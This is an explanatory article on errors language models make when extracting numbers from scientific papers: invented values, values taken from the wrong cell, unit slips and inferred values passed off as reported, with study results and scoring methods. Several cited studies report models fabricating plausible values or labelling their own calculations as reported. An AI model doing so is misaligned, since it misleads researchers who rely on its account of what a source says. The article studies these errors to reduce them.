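# Invented values and unit errors when language models copy numbers from scientific papers

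## How a language model turns a published table or figure into data

Data extraction means copying values from scientific papers into structured records with named fields such as material, property, value and unit. People long did this by hand, but many researchers now use large language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time in response to the text they receive. A vision-language model also accepts images, so a researcher can give it a whole page or a plot. These models are fast and cheap enough to process thousands of papers, but they sometimes return a number that appears nowhere in the paper, or attach the wrong label or unit to a number they copied correctly.

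Meta-analysts, who pool the results of many studies into one estimate, need the numbers from each study. Materials scientists want databases that they can search or use to train a machine-learning model. Sundaram, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Extraction of Multicomponent Alloy Data Using Large Language Models*, used a pipeline to extract 148,069 entries from the tables in 10,829 articles on alloys that mix several metals. They then used the entries to look for alloys that are more sustainable to produce. Liu, Booth and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Grounded Automatic Prompt Engineering for Extracting Lattice Constants of High-Entropy Alloys*, searched 2,267 papers mainly for lattice constants, which existing databases lacked and which models of alloy strength need as an input. Research agents, AI systems that read papers and plan or carry out experiments, also need numbers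 from papers. Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *MeasHalu*, tested models on turning written laboratory procedures into instructions that a machine could execute. In a real laboratory, a wrong quantity in those instructions would be used in the experiment.

### One value to follow

Suppose a table in a paper lists alloy A with a lattice constant of 0.319 nanometres (nm). The lattice constant is the edge length of the small box of atoms that repeats throughout a crystal. The person building the database has asked for ångströms (Å). There are ten ångströms in a nanometre, so the correct entry is 3.19. The next row of the table lists alloy B at 0.324 nm, and a figure in the paper plots both values.

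The paper is fictional, but the number comes from a real failure: Liu, Booth and colleagues caught Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, returning 0.319 Å for an alloy whose lattice constant was 3.19 Å. A correct record for alloy A would look like this:

```
{
  "alloy": "A",
  "phase": "BCC",
  "condition": "as-cast",
  "property": "lattice constant",
  "value": 3.19,
  "unit": "Å"
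}
```

"BCC" (body-centred cubic) describes how the atoms are arranged, and "as-cast" means that the metal has had no further treatment since it solidified. These fields matter as much as the number. Sundaram and colleagues give the example of a corrosion potential of −0.15 volts, which is of little use unless the reader also knows that the alloy was in salt water of a particular concentration and acidity.

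### From the page to the model

A paper can hold the value 0.319 in several forms, and the model receives something different in each case.

Most modern PDFs have a text layer that stores characters and their positions on the page, so software can copy "0.319 nm" out of a sentence exactly. Tables are harder because a typical PDF stores no cells, only characters that line up. The software has to flatten the table into a stream of text, and if it does this badly, a heading can end up far from its numbers, or an empty cell can vanish and shift the rest of the row to the left. Complicated layouts are a problem even when the model gets a picture of the table. Li, Sadekar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLMs for Scientific Information Extraction using the SciEx Framework*, found that merged cells and nested headings made it hard to tell which row and column a value belonged to. Sundaram and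 colleagues avoided PDFs by fetching each article from the publisher as XML, which marks rows and columns explicitly. They gave the model the tables along with their captions and footnotes, which often contain the unit.

Some figures are vector graphics, which store the coordinates of every line and marker, so in principle the file holds the position of alloy A's point very precisely. A language model usually doesn't receive those coordinates. According to Anthropic's *PDF support* and OpenAI's *File inputs*, both companies' systems turn each PDF page into an image and send it to the model with the page's extracted text. That text may include the axis labels, but not the positions of the markers.

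The other form is a pixel image, such as a scan, and by this point the vector figure has become one too. Anthropic's *Vision* explains that Claude models process images in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and that the system first shrinks any image that exceeds a size limit. In Anthropic's example, an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch measures 1,075 by 1,520 pixels and would need 39 × 55 = 2,145 patches. The limit for older Claude models is 1,568, so the system reduces the page to 924 by 1,307 pixels, which removes about a quarter of the pixels. Newer Claude models allow 4,784 patches and would process this page at full size. Even so, Anthropic warns that its models give only approximate positions for things in an image, and reading values from a plot depends on those positions.

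Sometimes a paper also comes with a spreadsheet. This is usually the best source because it can hold labeled values at full precision, but the whole file may not reach the model. OpenAI parses at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet, and it drops charts from Word documents and other non-PDF files. In the Claude app, according to Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude*, the model gets only the text of a PDF longer than 100 pages. If someone uploads a 150-page thesis and asks about a plot, the model will answer without having received the plot.

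Large projects add more steps. In SciEx, built by Li and colleagues, a conversion tool splits each PDF into passages of text and saves the tables and figures as images. A vision-language model turns the plots into data. For each round of extraction, a search step picks the five most relevant pieces, and a language model uses them to fill in the record. A value such as 0.319 can be lost or separated from its label at any of these steps.

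### From the model to the record

A language model writes in tokens, chunks of text that may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the input and what it has written so far, and software picks one. It might write the answer 3.19 as "3", then ".", then "19". If "0.319 nm" appears clearly beside "alloy A" in the input, the right tokens will usually be by far the most probable. The model also converts the value to ångströms by predicting tokens, unless ordinary code does the conversion, as *From unstructured to structured* (Chen, Xu and Cheng, 2026) recommends.

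A database needs a more regular format than prose, so the researcher supplies a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields and the type of value each may hold, and asks for the reply in JSON, the format of the record above. Many providers can enforce the schema during generation. According to Together AI's *Structured outputs*, the software does this by setting the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero at every step. The model then cannot write a word in the "value" field, but it can still write any number, and 3.19, 3.21 and 0.319 all fit the schema equally well. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* says that the reply will be valid JSON that matches the schema, unless the model refuses or the reply is cut short. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* warns that the contents can still be wrong.

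The schema can make invented values more likely. OpenAI requires the model to return something for every field, and warns that a model may hallucinate when the input is unrelated to the schema. The designer can allow "null" so that the model can leave a field empty, but the model may still return an invented value instead.

So generation itself never compares the finished number with the page. The page makes some tokens more probable, but so does the training data, which presumably includes many lattice constants. Most values for as-cast BCC alloys in the data of Liu, Booth and colleagues lay between 2.8 and 3.5 Å, so a model that never received the table can still write 3.21, and the number wouldn't look odd in the database. The most probable number is usually the correct copy, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this.

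### Four wrong versions of the record

| Error | Recorded value | What happened | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented value | 3.21 Å | The table never reached the model, which wrote a typical number | 0.6% |
| Misattributed value | 3.24 Å | The model took alloy B's number from the next row | 1.6% |
| Misread value | 3.15 Å | The model misjudged the height of alloy A's point in the plot | 1.3% |
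| Unit error | 0.319 Å | The model copied the digits in nanometres and labelled them ångströms | 90% |

Besides taking a value from a neighbouring row, a model can assign a value to the wrong material or property. Liu, Booth and colleagues found a lattice constant of 10.9 Å recorded for an alloy when it belonged to chromium carbide particles inside the alloy. From another paper, the model recorded the Burgers vector, a length that describes how a crystal deforms, as the lattice constant. Both numbers were in the papers, so searching for the digits would not have exposed the errors.

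Inferred values are a borderline case. The model calculates them from other information and returns them as if the paper had reported them. One paper in the same study described an alloy's lattice constant only indirectly, by comparing average atomic volumes, and OpenAI's GPT-5 calculated and returned a value of 3.194 Å. The result looked mathematically reasonable, but Liu, Booth and colleagues counted it as an error because they had asked for what the paper reported.

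### How researchers measure the errors

The table's last column gives the relative error, which is the absolute difference between the extracted and true values divided by the size of the true value. For the misread point, this is |3.15 − 3.19| / 3.19 = 0.0125, or about 1.3%.

A test usually sets a tolerance, the largest relative error that still counts as correct. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *DePlot*, a system for turning charts into tables, followed earlier work in allowing 5% when they scored answers to questions about charts. With that tolerance, three of the four wrong records above would pass. Lattice constants do not vary much. A program that ignored every paper and always answered 3.15 Å would be marked correct for any alloy with a lattice constant between 3.00 and 3.31 Å. A 5% tolerance is reasonable for a number that someone has to estimate from a plot, but it is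 much harder to defend for a number printed in a table.

Relative error also has a drawback for plots, because the same misreading produces a larger error when the true value is smaller. If a model reads the top of a bar as two units too high, the error is 20% when the true value is 10 and 2% when it is 100. *Assessing Y-Axis Influence* (2026) proposes dividing the difference between the model's reading and the true value by a fixed amount instead, one-fifth of the distance between the axis's main tick marks.

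Researchers often measure errors of scale in powers of ten, or dex. The error in dex is the absolute value of log₁₀(extracted / true). For the unit error, log₁₀(0.319 / 3.19) = −1, so the record is off by 1 dex, a factor of ten. An entry of 6.38 Å, twice the true value, would be off by 0.3 dex. Relative error is similar for a value ten times too small (90%) and one a thousand times too small (99.9%), but it is 900% for a value ten times too large.

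Whole datasets need different measures, such as precision, recall and F1. Liu, Booth and colleagues tested their improved instructions on seven papers in which experts had identified 22 alloys of the target type. The model returned 23 entries, of which 20 were right. Precision is the share of returned entries that are right, here 20/23 = 0.87. Recall is the share of true entries that the model found, here 20/22 = 0.91. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.87 × 0.91 / (0.87 + 0.91) = 0.89. An invented value for an alloy with no reported value lowers precision, and a skipped table lowers recall. A misattributed value tends to lower both, because it adds a wrong entry and leaves out the right one.

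These scores vary widely between projects. Sundaram and colleagues report a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.81 for their tables, so nearly everything they extracted was right, but they missed about a fifth of what they wanted. Li and colleagues, using OpenAI's GPT-4o on three collections of papers about viruses, got precision between 0.24 and 0.33 and recall between 0.36 and 0.61. The publisher's XML may well have contributed to the difference, but the virus task was also much harder. Many of the values were in figures, some of them in old scans, and one of the collections tracked 98 variables.

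### Why a score needs the labels

Calculating precision and recall requires deciding which extracted value to compare with which true value. A score called Relative Number Set Similarity (RNSS) matches the values without using their labels. It pairs numbers in the extracted table with numbers in the true table so that the total relative error is as small as possible, with each pair's error capped at 1. It then adds 1 for every unpaired number, divides the total by the count of numbers in the larger table, and subtracts the result from 1.

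Suppose the model swaps the two alloys and records 3.24 Å for A and 3.19 Å for B. Both records are wrong, but RNSS gives a perfect score of 1 because it pairs each number in {3.24, 3.19} with an identical number in {3.19, 3.24}. Any other swap would get the same score, however far apart the numbers were, because RNSS ignores what each number describes.

Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues proposed Relative Mapping Similarity (RMS) to replace RNSS. It treats each cell as a row heading, a column heading and a value, matches cells by their headings, and then compares the values. When six people rated 50 extracted tables, their ratings correlated at 0.87 with RMS and 0.46 with RNSS. *Publishing FAIR and Machine-actionable Reviews in Materials Science* (2026) uses RMS for this reason, while *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026) still reports RNSS alongside it.

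Checking labels doesn't always expose a swap, because RMS gives partial credit for numbers that are close. The swapped table would still score about 0.98, since 3.19 is so close to 3.24. If the model had instead swapped the lattice constants of an alloy (3.19 Å) and its carbide particles (10.9 Å), the score would fall to 0.15 or lower. For a property that varies this little, a test has to require the exact printed number under the right label to count a swap between neighbouring rows as two errors.

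## Invented and inferred values

In the example above, a model that never received the table filled the field with a typical lattice constant, 3.21 Å. Chatbots make a similar error when people ask about papers without supplying them. In *Using LLM-generated tools to extract information about reporting statistical software*, researchers gave free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the database numbers of five medical articles and asked which statistical software each article used. Two of the articles were narrative reviews that used no statistical software, but six of the eight answers about them named a program, sometimes with a version number. For the first review, ChatGPT answered R 3.3.0 and SAS 9.3, and Gemini answered SPSS 25.0. Across all five articles, only three of the 20 answers were right.

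Models can invent values even when they have the paper's text. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 117 publications about software that extracts data from clinical studies. Seventeen of these used large language models, and several reported that the models invented plausible information when a paper omitted it or only implied it. Some models made up the number of participants. When researchers fine-tuned one model on randomised trials and then gave it other kinds of study, it supplied details expected of a randomised trial.

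Participant numbers are easy to get wrong because papers often don't state the total. A trial might report 48 people in one group and 52 in the other, and mention later that seven dropped out. Anyone who wants the total has to add the groups and decide whether to count the seven. Schmidt and colleagues describe a project in which human annotators also filled in implied information themselves, which made their labels less consistent.

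Outright invention seems to be much rarer than omission. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2024 extract data from 36 clinical studies. In the first session with the basic instructions, the models had a total of 624 outcome values to fill in, such as numbers of deaths. Human reviewers judged five of the answers to be fabricated (0.8%), while the models missed 224 values that were in the papers (36%). Among 1,512 answers describing the studies, the reviewers found 14 fabrications, 11 of them from Gemini 1.5 Pro. These rates are averages over all fields, so they don't show how often a model fills in a required field when the paper reports no value for it.

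Invented numbers may also be hard to notice. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked ten scientists to judge a model's answers to questions about their own papers. The researchers told the model, an older open one called Mixtral 8x7B, to use only the sentences retrieved from the papers. In earlier tests the same system had invented quantitative results and cited table 19 of a paper with four tables. Only one of the ten scientists pointed out an invented numerical result when commenting freely, and a checklist of error types didn't lead any of the others to find one. The checklist did help several scientists notice invented citation details they had missed at first. These are counts of scientists who noticed an error, not of errors, so the answers may have contained few invented numbers.

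### Unreadable scans and familiar answers

When a value in a scan is illegible, the correct output is a blank, but vision-language models often write a value anyway.

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño et al., 2026) tested 17 systems that turn images into text, 13 of them vision-language models, on 175 microfilmed pages from the archives of Uruguay's dictatorship. Models that accepted free-form instructions were told not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable. On a patch of page with no recoverable text, most of the models shown still wrote plausible words. The words differed between models, which suggests that they came from patterns in language rather than faint traces in the image.

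The models also changed legible text. They replaced people's names with other names and countries with other countries, and they added names to lists. The replacements were usually the same type of thing as the originals, so the sentences still made sense. In a scientific table, a model could plausibly make a similar change by replacing an unusual lattice constant with a more typical one, but Gardella and colleagues don't report how often the models changed digits. They tested only models that could run on local computers, which excluded the strongest commercial models.

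A single wrong digit hardly changes the character error rate (CER), the usual measure of transcription quality. CER is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct a transcription, divided by the number of characters in the true text. If a model writes 3.19 where a 2,000-character page has 3.79, the CER rises by 0.05 percentage points. The best model in the test, Qwen 3.6 with reasoning switched on, had a median CER of 1.72%. Its mean was 11.17% because it failed badly on a few pages.

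*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 400 images of identity cards, receipts and similar documents with blurred or covered characters. A correct answer had to include the clear characters and any damaged ones that a person could still recognise, and leave a blank for the rest. To score an answer, they divided the number of edits needed to correct it by the length of the answer or the correct text, whichever was longer, and subtracted the result from 1. If a card shows "47_2", with the third digit destroyed, and the model writes "4752", one character in four is wrong and the score is 0.75.

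GPT-4o averaged 30%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 27% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 35%. GPT-4o scored only 23% on the *clear* characters, so something other than invention, perhaps the required answer format, must have lowered its score. The averages therefore don't show that the models invented two-thirds of the characters.

He and colleagues got their more useful result by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with rewards for copying readable characters and leaving unreadable ones blank. Its score reached 58%. On three standard tests of reading undamaged images, it scored 180, 179 and 183, compared with 181, 181 and 182 before training. So the model learned to leave gaps while reading ordinary images almost as well as before, although part of the training data came from the same collection of receipts as part of the test.

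### When the model works out a value

The 3.194 Å that GPT-5 calculated in the study by Liu, Booth and colleagues is a different case because it had a basis in the paper's comparison of atomic volume between the alloy, TiVNbMoTa, and a related one, TiVNbTa. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned 3.195 Å. Both models used extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which ran without extended reasoning, returned no value.

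The repeating box of the crystal is a cube of volume *a*³, where *a* is the lattice constant. If two alloys have the same crystal structure, their boxes hold the same number of atoms, so the ratio of their average atomic volumes equals the ratio of their *a*³. The second alloy's lattice constant is therefore the first's multiplied by the cube root of the second-to-first volume ratio. A 0.1% difference in volume changes the result by about 0.001 Å, so rounding is enough to explain why one model got 3.194 and the other 3.195.

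Liu, Booth and colleagues then ran the same paper again with different settings:

| Model | Reasoning setting | Runs that returned an inferred value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Default | 2 of 4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Off | 0 of 3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Up to 1,024 tokens | 1 of 4 |
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 2 of 4 |

Gemini and Claude returned a value in three of eight runs with reasoning on and "Not found" in all six runs with it off. The researchers concluded that reasoning caused the inferred values, which is probably right, but the counts alone are weak evidence. If reasoning made no difference, all three values would still fall among the reasoning runs about 15% of the time. GPT-5 also returned a value in half its runs at the minimal reasoning setting. The models' written reasoning is better evidence. Two of Claude's logs show the calculation,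 although only one of its four runs returned the result.

Given a carefully written prompt for simple copying, Claude 4.5 Sonnet with reasoning off returned no false entries across the 46 papers used for checking. With reasoning on, it returned two, both from reading too much into indirect information, and found no more of the true values. With a cruder prompt, newer models did well and reasoning seemed to help, because the model could infer what the researchers wanted.

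Whether a correct inference is an error depends on what the database is for. Someone pooling clinical trials usually wants the model to add 48 and 52 participants rather than answer "Not found". Liu, Booth and colleagues wanted measured lattice constants, and they used the data to train a program that predicts lattice constants from composition. If a paper's atomic volumes were themselves estimated from composition, the program would be learning the formula behind those estimates, and its test scores would count agreement with that formula as agreement with experiment. An inferred value is also harder to check because its digits appear nowhere in the paper, and in this case the model returned it in some runs but not in other, identical ones.

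I think the sensible solution is to keep the inference but store it separately:

```
{
  "alloy": "TiVNbMoTa",
  "property": "lattice constant",
  "value": null,
  "status": "not reported",
  "inferred_value": 3.194,
  "unit": "Å",
  "inferred_from": "comparison of atomic volume with TiVNbTa"
}
```

A user who wants only reported values can ignore the last three fields. But relying on the model for the status would be unwise. In Gemini's summary of its reasoning, the comparison between the two alloys "provides" the lattice constant, so the model might well have labelled its own calculation as reported. If the record also includes the calculation's inputs, ordinary code can repeat the calculation and a person can look up the inputs.

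### Training a model to avoid measurement errors

Most extraction projects change the instructions and leave the model as it is. Huang and colleagues instead trained small models specifically to extract measurements. They began by sorting the errors into five types:

| Type | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | Returns a number that is absent from the text, or a string that contains no valid number |
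| Out-of-scope | Extracts digits that aren't a measurement, such as "Fig. 4" or the name "4S RNA" |
| Misclassification | Extracts too many words, so that the quantity includes, say, the name of the material |
| Inference bias | Gets one part wrong, such as the material, and carries the mistake into the parts that depend on it |
| Role definition | Confuses the thing measured with the property measured |

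The first two types apply to quantities, and the last two apply to the relations between a quantity and what it describes. Misclassification applies to both. Invented values fall under fabrication. The 3.194 Å above presumably would too, since the taxonomy has no separate category for a number that the model calculated correctly. "Inference bias" covers errors that spread from one field to the next, so it doesn't fit this case despite its name.

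The training for quantities had three stages and started from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

1. A conventional program called Quantulum searched the abstracts of scientific papers for quantities. A language model checked the results, which contained many mistakes, and wrote out its reasoning. The small models learned to imitate about 20,000 of these worked examples.
2. A language model received passages from MeasEval, a collection of scientific text in which people have marked the measurements, together with the correct answers. It wrote the steps leading to each answer. Huang and colleagues kept the examples whose conclusion matched the human labels, and the small models learned from those.
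3. The small models then practised by reinforcement learning. For each passage, a model wrote a group of answers and a program scored them. The training made answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

The score in the third stage is a weighted sum of four terms:

R = w₁·r_format + w₂·r_scope + w₃·r_fabrication + w₄·r_misclassification

The format term is 1 if the answer has the required sections in the right order and 0 otherwise. The scope term subtracts points for strings such as "Fig. 1" and adds points in proportion to precision, measured against the human labels. The fabrication term subtracts points for every extracted string that two quantity-reading programs do not recognise as a number or physical quantity. The misclassification term adds points for overlap with the words that people marked and subtracts points for extra words.

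The fabrication term catches nonsense but misses plausible invented values, which are dangerous because they look correct. If the passage gives 3.19 Å and the model returns 3.21 Å, the penalty is zero because the programs recognise "3.21 Å" as a valid quantity. The scope and misclassification terms do penalise this error, because they compare the model's output with human labels.

The ablations, in which Huang and colleagues removed one part of the training at a time, fit this reading. On finding quantities, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.812 with the full training, 0.779 without the fabrication term and 0.735 without the scope term. Removing all reinforcement learning lowered its score the most, to 0.539. For the largest model, removing the scope term lowered the score from 0.849 to 0.739. Models that learned only from the human-labelled passages did worst, at 0.35 to 0.41.

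In a second branch of the training, which dealt with relations, the model first finds the sentence that contains a quantity and then identifies the quantity's unit, the thing measured and the property. The scoring program checks that the sentence occurs in the passage and gives a bonus for recovering all the parts. One test passage described samples that researchers had annealed at up to 798 °C in a furnace. The model assigned the temperature to the furnace before reinforcement learning and to the samples afterwards.

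For complete measurements with all their relations, the largest trained model reached an F1 of 0.512. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.440 and GPT-5 reached 0.406 with instructions that also started from the sentence. A combination of six models from a 2021 competition had scored slightly higher than all three, at 0.519. On 135 passages from newer papers with unfamiliar units and expressions, the trained model's lead over Gemini was larger, with scores of 0.578 and 0.462.

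These results show that a small trained model can beat much larger general ones from 2025 at this task. They are weaker evidence about invention, because F1 also falls when a model misses a value or marks the wrong words. Huang and colleagues tested the method on text passages, not on tables or figures. A model that has learned to find the right sentence has no obvious advantage with a table, where the label may be a column heading many rows from the value.

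### Letting the model leave a field empty

The easiest precaution is to tell the model what to write when there is no value. Liu, Booth and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to return "Not found" and included a sample record that did so. The model used this option often. Of the 4,648 alloy entries it extracted, 2,787 (60%) had no lattice constant. The researchers checked 46 papers for one class of alloy and found that, leaving out the obvious unit errors, the model had extracted 41 of the 44 true lattice constants, so the option to return "Not found" didn't lead it to skip much of that data.

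That isn't a clean test of the instruction, because nobody ran the same prompt without it. The earlier prompt, which had a recall of 0.27, already allowed "None", and the new one differed in other ways, such as asking for every alloy in a paper. The instruction also doesn't always work. The models that returned 3.194 and 3.195 Å were allowed to write "Not found", and the models that invented words for the Uruguayan archive were allowed to write "[ilegible]". Such an instruction helps only if the model treats the value as missing, and these models had produced something that fitted the field.

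How cautious the model should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a blank does harm *m*, a wrong value does harm *w*, and the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right. Returning the answer has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*w*, so the model should answer only when *p* is greater than 1 − *m*/*w*. If a wrong value does ten times as much harm as a blank, the answer needs more than a 90% chance of being right. *Automated literature research and review-generation method based on large language models* describes a system that follows this logic loosely, concentrating on removing fabricated or inconsistent content and tolerating more omissions. In the clinical data that Oami and colleagues studied, models missed 224 outcome values and fabricated five, so greater caution could easily worsen omissions, the larger problem.

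A blank entry should also include the reason the value is missing. In the alloy study, the model received text and tables but no figures for 2,093 of the 2,267 papers. For those papers, "not found" means that the model found no value in the text or tables, but the lattice constant may still be in a plot. With separate codes for "not reported", "illegible" and "source not supplied", a person could see which papers are worth opening. The person running the pipeline can fill in "source not supplied" without asking the model, because the software can log which files it sends.

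A test can measure the benefit of these instructions only if it includes fields with no reported value. *Trial Files* compares summaries of clinical trials with the published abstracts, and counts a summary as free of error if it correctly states that something was not reported. A test made up entirely of reported values would give a model no credit for leaving a field empty, and would favour a model that always returns a number.

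## Correct numbers taken from the wrong table cell

In the running example, the table has one heading above each column, so a model that has found the row for alloy A is unlikely to pick the wrong cell. Real tables are often harder. A heading may stretch across several columns, one label may apply to a whole block of rows, and a blank cell may mean "same as above". People see these relationships from the positions of the cells on the page. Flattening the table into a sequence of tokens removes those positions, so the model has to guess the relationships unless the software records them explicitly.

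### What a flattened table loses

Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, compare the common ways of writing a table as text. CSV separates the cells of a row with commas and Markdown separates them with vertical bars, but neither has syntax for merged cells. HTML uses "colspan=2" to mark a cell that covers two columns and "rowspan=2" to mark one that covers two rows. HTML is also longer, with the average table in their tests taking 392 tokens, compared with 217 in Markdown.

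Suppose the paper on alloys A and B has a table with two quantities, each measured on the as-cast metal and again after annealing, a heat treatment:

```
         Lattice constant (nm)    Burgers vector (nm)
Alloy    As-cast    Annealed      As-cast    Annealed
A        0.319      0.317         0.276      0.275
B        0.324      0.322         0.281      0.279
```

The word "Alloy" sits in a cell two rows high, and each quantity has a heading two columns wide. Now suppose that a converter handles the wide headings properly, writing each one once with a blank cell after it, but ignores the height of the "Alloy" cell. The second line of headings then has four entries for five columns, and the converter fills it from the left:

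```
| Alloy   | Lattice constant (nm) |         | Burgers vector (nm) |       |
| As-cast | Annealed              | As-cast | Annealed            |       |
| A       | 0.319                 | 0.317   | 0.276               | 0.275 |
| B       | 0.324                 | 0.322   | 0.281               | 0.279 |
```

Each value now sits under the heading for the column to its right. A model that follows the columns literally will record alloy A's as-cast lattice constant as 3.17 Å instead of 3.19 Å. The error is only 0.6%, but it affects every alloy in the table. If the converter had lost the width of the "Lattice constant" heading instead, "Burgers vector" would shift one column left, and 0.317 would be recorded as a Burgers vector. In both cases the digits and the unit are correct.

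One remedy is to combine the headings into a single one, such as "Lattice constant (nm), as-cast". The instructions in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Markdown Conversion of Financial Tables* (2025) do this, turning "Group" above "2024" into "2024 Group". Those in *ParseBench* (2026) specify HTML with merged cells for tables already in the document, and combined headings for tables the model makes from charts.

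Other information in a table is harder to preserve. A line such as "Annealed at 900 °C" may apply to every row below it until the next such line. If a search step cuts the table into passages, the lower rows can reach the model without that label. Rows can also lose their headings when a table continues on a second page and the journal doesn't repeat them. A raised "a" beside 0.319 may mean that the value was calculated, not measured, but converting the table to plain text can produce "0.319a" or leave the footnote several pages away from the number.

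Blank cells are ambiguous even in the printed table. If "as-cast" appears beside the first of five alloys and the next four cells are empty, the label probably applies to all five. An empty cell in a column of measurements usually means nobody measured the value. Under the instructions for financial tables, the model is supposed to fill the missing cells of a short row with dashes. A later program could easily read those dashes as "no value" in both cases.

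It isn't clear how often lost structure leads to wrong answers. Kim and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4,356 questions about 1,089 artificial tables. Accuracy dropped when the tables had merged cells and dropped further when they had headings on several levels. But the format hardly mattered, with the models giving exactly the right answer 81.2% of the time on average with HTML and 81.0% with Markdown. They probably inferred the missing structure from the contents, as a person would on seeing "As-cast" above a list of alloys.

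The questions may also have been too easy to reveal a difference, because Kim and colleagues kept only those for which two small models both gave the same answer as the model that wrote the question. On HiTab, a collection of real tables with many merged cells, the average score was 29.5% even with HTML, though the strict scoring may have rejected some correct answers because they were in a different form.

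The order of the rows can also affect what a model notices. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, asked three models to find rows whose errors would change the answer to a question. GPT-5 Mini found all the faulty rows in 43.9% of trials when they were near the top of the table, and in 60.6% when the researchers moved the same rows to the bottom. The other two models also did better with the rows at the bottom. The models were looking for errors rather than copying values, so this is only indirect evidence about extraction.

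### Misquoting a table that arrived intact

Models also make mistakes with complete, properly labelled tables. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, call these data referencing errors and divide them into two types:

- **Incorrect citation:** the response contains a value or label that doesn't match the table, because the model confused rows or columns, changed the value or made it up.
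- **Omitted information:** the response leaves out part of a set that it needed, such as one row from a list of all the rows.

Incorrect citation therefore covers both misattributed and invented values, and the published rates don't separate them.

In one example, a model was asked which country in a medal table had the most silver medals. It listed the silver counts for ten countries and got nine right, but for the Soviet Union it gave seven, the number of golds (written as "\*7\*"), instead of three. So it named the Soviet Union as the winner instead of Sweden, which had four silvers.

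Qwen3-8B had to count the first places in a table of 20 cycling results. It listed only 19 of the results, leaving out a first place. It went through the table several more times but repeated its own incomplete list, and it answered 16 instead of 17.

Yang and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge to find such errors automatically. They split each response wherever the model had written "Wait", which often marks the start of a recheck, and gave the judge one piece at a time, along with the table, the question and the correct answer. When the judge wasn't given the correct answer, it accepted the Soviet Union's seven silvers. Three annotators with PhD-level training checked 100 judgments and, on average, found 92.67% of them correct.

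The table below shows the share of responses with at least one error. WTQ has questions about Wikipedia tables, TableBench has fact-checking and calculation questions, and FinQA has questions about company finances. In SciTab, the model judges whether a table supports a claim from a scientific paper, and in ToTTo, it writes a description of a table.

| Model | Task | Table format | Responses with an error |
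|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | WTQ | JSON | 14.04% |
| Qwen3-8B | WTQ, with a warning | JSON | 12.50% |
| Qwen3-8B | WTQ | Markdown | 14.34% |
| Qwen3-8B | WTQ | CSV | 17.54% |
| Qwen3-8B | TableBench | JSON | 10.55% |
| Qwen3-8B | FinQA | JSON | 33.57% |
| Qwen3-8B | SciTab | JSON | 14.06% |
| Qwen3-8B | ToTTo | JSON | 18.45% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | WTQ | JSON | 35.52% |
| Qwen3-4B | WTQ | JSON | 16.18% |
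| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | WTQ | JSON | 17.56% |
| Table-R1-Zero-7B | WTQ | JSON | 19.29% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | WTQ | JSON | 46.04% |
| Distill-Llama-8B | WTQ | JSON | 37.96% |
| Llama 4 Scout | WTQ | JSON | 46.48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | WTQ | JSON | 5.71% |

Warning Qwen3-8B to use only the table and not to omit, miscite or fabricate anything reduced the number of responses with an error from about 610 to about 540 on the 4,344 questions in WTQ. Table-R1-Zero-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with extra training on table questions, was more accurate than the original model (76% versus 43%) but had a slightly higher rate of referencing errors. Sampling a new response often removes the error, and Yang and colleagues trained a small critic model to decide when to do so.

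These models are all fairly small. The paper gives their size as 1.7 to 20 billion parameters, which for Llama 4 Scout must mean the parameters active for each token, since the whole model has about 109 billion. Larger models could have much lower rates. The lowest rate in the table, 5.71% for gpt-oss-20b, is the least certain. If the judge wrongly flagged 3% of clean responses, about half of that 5.71% would be false alarms.

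These rates include slips in the model's reasoning that never reach the final answer, so they don't measure how often wrong numbers would enter a database. On WTQ, 47% of Qwen3-8B's faulty responses still ended with the right answer. On SciTab, 66% did, because a small misquotation need not change whether a claim is judged true or false. In one response, Qwen3-8B wrote 0.704 where the table had 0.714, and correctly concluded that 0.763 was higher than both. In data extraction, the misquoted number would itself be the answer, so the same slip would produce a wrong record.

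### When copying works and choosing rows doesn't

*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, November 2026) describes a system that got much better results from simply copying numbers. The system collects results from papers about machine learning on networks, such as molecules or citation links. It reads each paper's LaTeX source, the code used to typeset the paper. A language model decides which tables contain results for which dataset, then extracts them one dataset at a time. By October 2026, the system had extracted 27,723 usable results from 885 papers.

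Ritzert gave six models the same ten papers and compared, in pairs, the numbers they copied. Outside QM9, a molecular dataset that also caused trouble with units, the numbers differed by more than rounding in only 30 of 16,298 comparisons (0.18%). Those 30 involved, for example, different experimental settings, variants of a method, and confused rows or columns.

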